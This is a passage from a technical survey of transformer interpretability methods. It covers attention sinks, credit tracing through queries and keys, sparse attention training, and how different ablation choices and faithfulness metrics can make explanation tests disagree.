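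Some of the terms that determine where a head attends do not depend on the meaning of the words. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's attention sink to the interaction between the query bias and the first token's positional embedding after an MLP has transformed it. Giving the first token the second token's positional embedding nearly eliminated the sink, while setting the first token's word embedding to zero left it intact. Unlike a key bias, the query bias can affect the attention weights, because its product with the key varies between positions.

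### Tracing credit through queries, keys and values

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that traces a prediction back to the input through queries and keys as well as values. For each earlier component, UNPACK calculates how much the component adds to each key position's score, then takes the standard deviation of these amounts. In the example, A adds 4, 4 and 4, so its standard deviation is 0. B adds 2, 0 and 0, which gives 0.94.

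UNPACK then divides the credit for the prediction among the components and passes it back layer by layer to the input tokens. In the main version, each attention step splits the credit equally among the queries, keys and values. Like AttnLRP's equal split, this is a convention and isn't based on how much each route matters on the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 100 prompts for indirect object identification. In GPT-2 small, the best version gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of the prompts. A version that traced attention scores only through the keys did so on 21%. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correct name received the most credit on every prompt.

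Many methods would rank the correct name highly because the model copies it from the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how the method treats the repeated name, by explaining that name's logit minus the correct name's logit. The first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. In prompts with three different names, a name in the second mention's position received 23.9% for its own prediction and 8.7% for the prediction of another name. These results fit the known mechanism, in which the second mention helps suppress the repeated name.

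UNPACK also found the connection that explanations with frozen weights miss. When Chen and colleagues traced a Name Mover's query backwards, the S-Inhibition heads appeared on every prompt, and the highest-ranked of them had a median rank of 1. On at least 95% of the traces, the method found the other two connections they tested. But they already knew which connections to look for and whether each one passed through queries, keys or values. Without that knowledge, MLPs and early heads can dominate the rankings because so many paths pass through them.

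The knockout tests measure effects more directly, but they test the scores for components, not the credit for input tokens. Chen and colleagues scored components of five Pythia models on 1,000 ordinary sentences. They subtracted one component at a time from the inputs to later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the average Spearman correlation between a component's score and the drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. When they subtracted components from the inputs to later MLPs instead, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.96.

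These correlations are high, but each is based on about five components per layer, chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Such components are easier to rank correctly than components of similar importance. The appendix also describes the tested attention score as a sum of absolute averages, which seems to differ from the standard deviation in the main text.

Another reason not to apply the knockout results to the token credit is that UNPACK divides the credit it passes back through a key in proportion to what each component adds to the score of that one position. In the example, this rule would give A two thirds of the credit and B one third, even though removing A has no effect. Unlike the standard deviation, this later step doesn't account for competition between positions. Chen and colleagues describe the method as an account of what the model computed, not of what it would compute after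 a change. They tested the token credit only on indirect object identification.

### Training a model to use fewer connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model so that there would be less attention to explain. They put a gate on every connection between a query and a key:

$$g_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j$$

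Each gate is open (1) or closed (0), and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the dot product into the probability that the gate is open. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to a chosen target.

The gates change two things that make ordinary attention hard to explain. Whether a gate opens depends only on its own query and key, not on other positions. And because the gates act after the softmax, closing one removes exactly $a_{ij} v_j$ from the head's output without increasing the other weights. The softmax still makes the weights depend on one another, so deleting a token can change how much the other tokens contribute.

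Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Only 0.22% of the attention connections remained in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. The prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. OLMo also largely kept its performance on benchmarks.

They then used activation patching to rank the components and find the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The altered models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. In attribution graphs, fewer heads carried each edge, which made it easier to identify those heads and explain their attention.

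These explanations describe the altered model. The original may have used different heads or spread the same computation over many more of them, even if the two models have similar prediction errors. Explaining a model already in use would require replacing it with the sparse version or showing separately that the two work the same way.

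## What ablation measures and why tests disagree

Almost every comparison so far has used ablation to test explanations. When a contribution doesn't match the ablation result, the explanation may be wrong, or the ablation may be a poor test of it. The ablation may have put the model in a state that never occurs in use, or measured something the explanation was never meant to predict.

### Choosing a replacement

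Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result several-fold. Suppose a head adds 6 to a logit when the prompt contains "Mary" and 4 when it contains "John", and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The table shows the effect of each replacement on a "Mary" prompt if no later component changes its output in response.

| Replacement | New output | Fall in the logit |
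|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Average over all prompts | 5 | 1 |
| Output from a "John" prompt | 4 | 2 |

Zero ablation measures the importance of everything the head writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes only what is particular to this prompt. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. It measures the difference between the two prompts, so the result depends on which other prompt is used. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction between zero and mean ablation, and uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

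Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers often want to keep the constant part, because doing so isolates a narrow task.

Any of these replacements can leave the model in an unnatural state. The head in the example never outputs 0 or 5. It does output 4, but not while the model's other heads are processing "Mary". Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation may leave activations that no input could produce. Training never covered such states, so the model may behave erratically in them.

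The choice between zeros and averages sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, while performance on general tasks fell by 1% with either method. But these heads were chosen because removing them does a lot of damage, and the two methods may agree less about heads with small effects.

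Ablating an input token also requires choosing what to put in its place. Deleting the token moves later tokens to new positions. Blocking attention to it keeps the positions but leaves a gap that may never have occurred in training. A mask token fills the gap but still receives attention.

The choice can even determine whether a test includes the softmax's response. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2, 2 and −1, blocking attention to the third token raises the output by 0.6. Replacing that token with a mask token that has the same score and a value of zero would raise the output by only 0.2, as the fixed-weight contribution predicts.

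### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose a model's output is $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two heads and both equal 1. Removing either head leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out ablation therefore gives each head a score of zero, although together they produce the whole output.

The zeros correctly show that the model can do without either head, but it may still use them. People tend to misread a score of zero as meaning that the model doesn't use the head. Kadem and Zheng conclude that in such cases importance isn't a property of a single component, because it depends on which others are present.

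*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found something similar in a real model. With all the heads of Llama-3B zeroed except a comparison set labelled "near-zero", the model kept 69.9% of its accuracy. Removing only that set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. Redundancy could explain this, but so could interference from the other heads, which zeroing them may have removed.

### Self-repair after an ablation

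Redundant heads are already active before an ablation, whereas in self-repair a later component changes its output after the ablation and makes up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues saw self-repair in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads took over some of the copying when the Name Mover heads were ablated.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one that asks for Honus Wagner's sport. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the predicted word's logit with the effect of replacing that layer's output by outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller than the contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

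After attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, the size of the missing contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. Early layers, by contrast, had large effects but made almost no direct contribution. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected, can't be the only cause of self-repair.

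A logit can recover after ablation without a backup taking over. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. If the layer is removed, the MLP subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The logit would fall by the same amount if there were instead a backup head that added 0.7 only when the layer was missing. In the intact model, the layer's net influence is 0.3 with the subtracting MLP but the full 1 with the backup head. McGrath and colleagues found both patterns, and by layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that subtracted less.

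Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta c$$

where $\Delta c$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average. But the amount of repair varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some heads with large contributions showed no clear relation between contribution and effect.

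Part of this repair comes from normalisation, which no one would call a backup system. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c$$

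If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank the divisor on 91% of those tokens. Using the head's average output shrank it on 99%, and using zeros shrank it on all of them. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's output had been increasing that logit.

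They estimate that in many layers normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they acknowledge that this figure is rough. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, which would give a positive average even if the true values were only noise around zero.

Single neurons can also do part of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons differ between prompts, so researchers can't prevent the repair by switching off a fixed set before an ablation.

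### Compensation before anything is removed

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the compensation already happens in the intact model. The paper compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between such neighbours was about −0.2.

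They then changed the strength of one layer's output before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, and the opposition varied roughly in proportion to the strength. Removing the output could make the next layer push in the same direction as the removed output, which looks like self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removal creates a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this reversal may have a separate cause. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this opposition between neighbouring layers, so the opposition can't explain all self-repair.

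*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that compensation is a fixed coefficient of the intact model. Zero, mean and resample ablation all reveal this coefficient, but they change the head's output by different amounts, or "doses". In the "Mary" example, a later component might subtract 0.7 for every unit the head writes. The falls of 6, 1 and 2 would then shrink to 1.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The three ablations would still give different effect sizes, but compensation would reduce each by 70%.

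A single coefficient may not fit the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, and its value may also depend on which connections the experimenter cuts. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared two interventions on retrieval heads in Pythia-410M. Removing the heads completely made backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads barely changed the backup heads, but it made copy-suppression heads, which normally suppress words that earlier heads have promoted, contribute more. So the backup heads seem to respond to changes in the wider computation rather than to the missing input.

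### Leave-one-out against deletion tests

Leave-one-out and deletion tests both remove tokens, but they can rank explanations in opposite orders. You et al. found that CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP does on SST. They also ran a deletion test in both directions. Lower is better in the first column of the table, and higher is better in the others.

| Ranking | SST, highest first | SST, lowest first | SST, gap | IMDb, gap |
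|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Rollout | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

In the deletion test on SST, AttnLRP scores slightly higher than CP-LRP, although its correlation with leave-one-out is less than half of CP-LRP's. Leave-one-out scores slightly lower than both on SST and less than half as high as either on IMDb. This can happen because leave-one-out removes one token from the full text, but every step of a deletion test after the first starts from a text that already has tokens missing.

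Redundancy alone can make leave-one-out scores and Shapley values rank words in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the logit for "negative" if a review contains "awful" or "terrible" or both, and 1 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words has a logit of 4. The leave-one-out scores are 0 for "awful", 0 for "terrible" and 1 for "slow". The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

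| Order of removal | One word removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: slow, awful, terrible | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Shapley: awful, terrible, slow | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |

The Shapley values do better on this test, where a lower average is better, even though their correlation with the leave-one-out scores is −1. They also do better when the lowest-ranked words are removed first. Leave-one-out is right about the first step but wrong about the second, because "awful" matters only once "terrible" has been removed.

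Leave-one-out may do so badly on IMDb because long reviews tend to repeat their evidence. A simpler possible reason is that the scores and the deletion test used different interventions. The leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens, but You et al. removed IMDb tokens in blocks of 16 during the test to save time.

The small gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST probably shouldn't count for much. When You and colleagues kept AttnLRP's rules in the first layer and held the attention weights fixed in the other eleven, the deletion score rose from CP-LRP's 0.79 to 0.98, while the correlation with leave-one-out stayed at 0.52. Changing the rules in one layer thus changed the deletion score almost five times as much as switching between the two methods did.

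### Metrics for vision transformers

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three sets of images. It used four common metrics, all of which remove pixels cumulatively in steps of 10%. On these metrics, random scores did about as well as real explanations and beat some of them. Integrated gradients came first on the three metrics that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and last on the one that starts with the lowest-ranked pixels.

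One image from Wu and colleagues suggests how random scores can do so well. Removing the top-ranked 30% of its pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from a good explanation, raw attention or random numbers. The remaining 70% of the test could therefore hardly separate the methods. They suspect that confidence fell because the altered image was unlike any in the model's training data.

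An alternative test, SaCo, splits the pixels into ten groups by score and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also has at least as large an effect, the difference in their scores counts in the explanation's favour; otherwise, it counts against it. The result lies between −1 and 1, and random scores should get about 0. Attention from the last layer scored 0.18, and attention combined across layers scored 0.25. Weighting by gradients raised these figures to 0.38 and 0.46.

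SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older metrics, which correlated at 0.48 on average with one another. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older metrics miss something, but it doesn't show that SaCo is the better test in general. Because SaCo removes each group from an otherwise complete image, it has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out. In the example with "awful" and "terrible", treating each word as a group, SaCo would give the leave-one-out scores a perfect 1 and the Shapley values −1, whereas the deletion test favors the Shapley values.

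The ranking of methods also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT, an attention-based method, ranks sixth of the ten methods with 5 groups and second with 20. CP-LRP scores 0.02 with ten groups, which is close to random and far below rollout's 0.25. But in the removal test that Achtibat and colleagues ran on a vision transformer, CP-LRP scored almost twice as high as rollout. Differences between the implementations may explain some of this reversal.

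### Circuits and the choice of ablation

The same problem affects tests of circuits, the small sets of heads and MLPs that are supposed to carry out a task. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that such a test involves:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along certain connections
- what to replace it with
- at which token positions to do so
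- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit for indirect object identification as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. A head left intact in that test keeps all its connections, including those outside the circuit. The direction of patching also matters, because pasting clean activations for the circuit into a corrupted run can let clean information spread through connections outside the circuit. Pasting corrupted activations into every connection outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this.

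Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to the details of the ablation, and concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, a circuit tested against prompts with three unrelated names has to explain only what differs between those prompts and the originals.

Later studies give more reasons for caution. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested attribution methods by replacing values with ones from another input, then with zeros. Gradient-based methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy programming mistake. Setting part of an attention layer's final output to zero doesn't remove one head, because the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the model already fails at a task, since removing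 a head can't make it fail more often.

With these problems fixed, the study ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing them affected a copying task. The ranking was almost the same on new data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Removing the top five heads clearly had a larger effect than removing random heads or others from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust, so even a very repeatable ablation result may not reveal what a head does.

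### Matching the intervention to the explanation

A fair test changes what the explanation claims to describe and holds fixed what the explanation holds fixed.

| Explanation | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|
| Contributions at fixed attention weights | Remove the value vector or the head's output and keep all recorded attention weights |
| A heat map used to predict what happens without a word | Remove the word and recompute everything, also in combination with other words |
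| An account of why the model treats two prompts differently | Replace activations with those from the other prompt |
| An account of where a head attends | Change its queries, keys or attention weights and leave its value vectors alone |
| A circuit made of connections | Replace the connections outside the circuit, not whole heads |

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on all the positions the head can attend to, which is one possible way to test an account of where it attends. The head still moves information, but it draws equally on every position. This can also change how much the head writes if it usually attends to a sink. If the sink has a weight of 0.98 and there are 20 positions, equal weights raise the total weight on the other tokens from 0.02 to 0.95, and a head that wrote almost nothing may start writing a large vector.

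*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removed a head while keeping every layer's attention weights from an ordinary run. The removal could change later value vectors but not where later heads attended, so this intervention suits explanations that treat attention weights as fixed. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation, which suggests that changes in attention contributed little to the effects the study measured.

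Most tests in this field could run both the frozen and the ordinary ablation on the same prompts with little extra work. If a fixed-weight explanation predicts the frozen ablation well and the ordinary one badly, it is accurate about the value route, and the difference between the two ablations shows how much of the effect passes through later attention weights. If it also fails to predict the frozen ablation, changing attention weights can't be the only reason, and the MLPs and the normalisation divisors are the next places to look.
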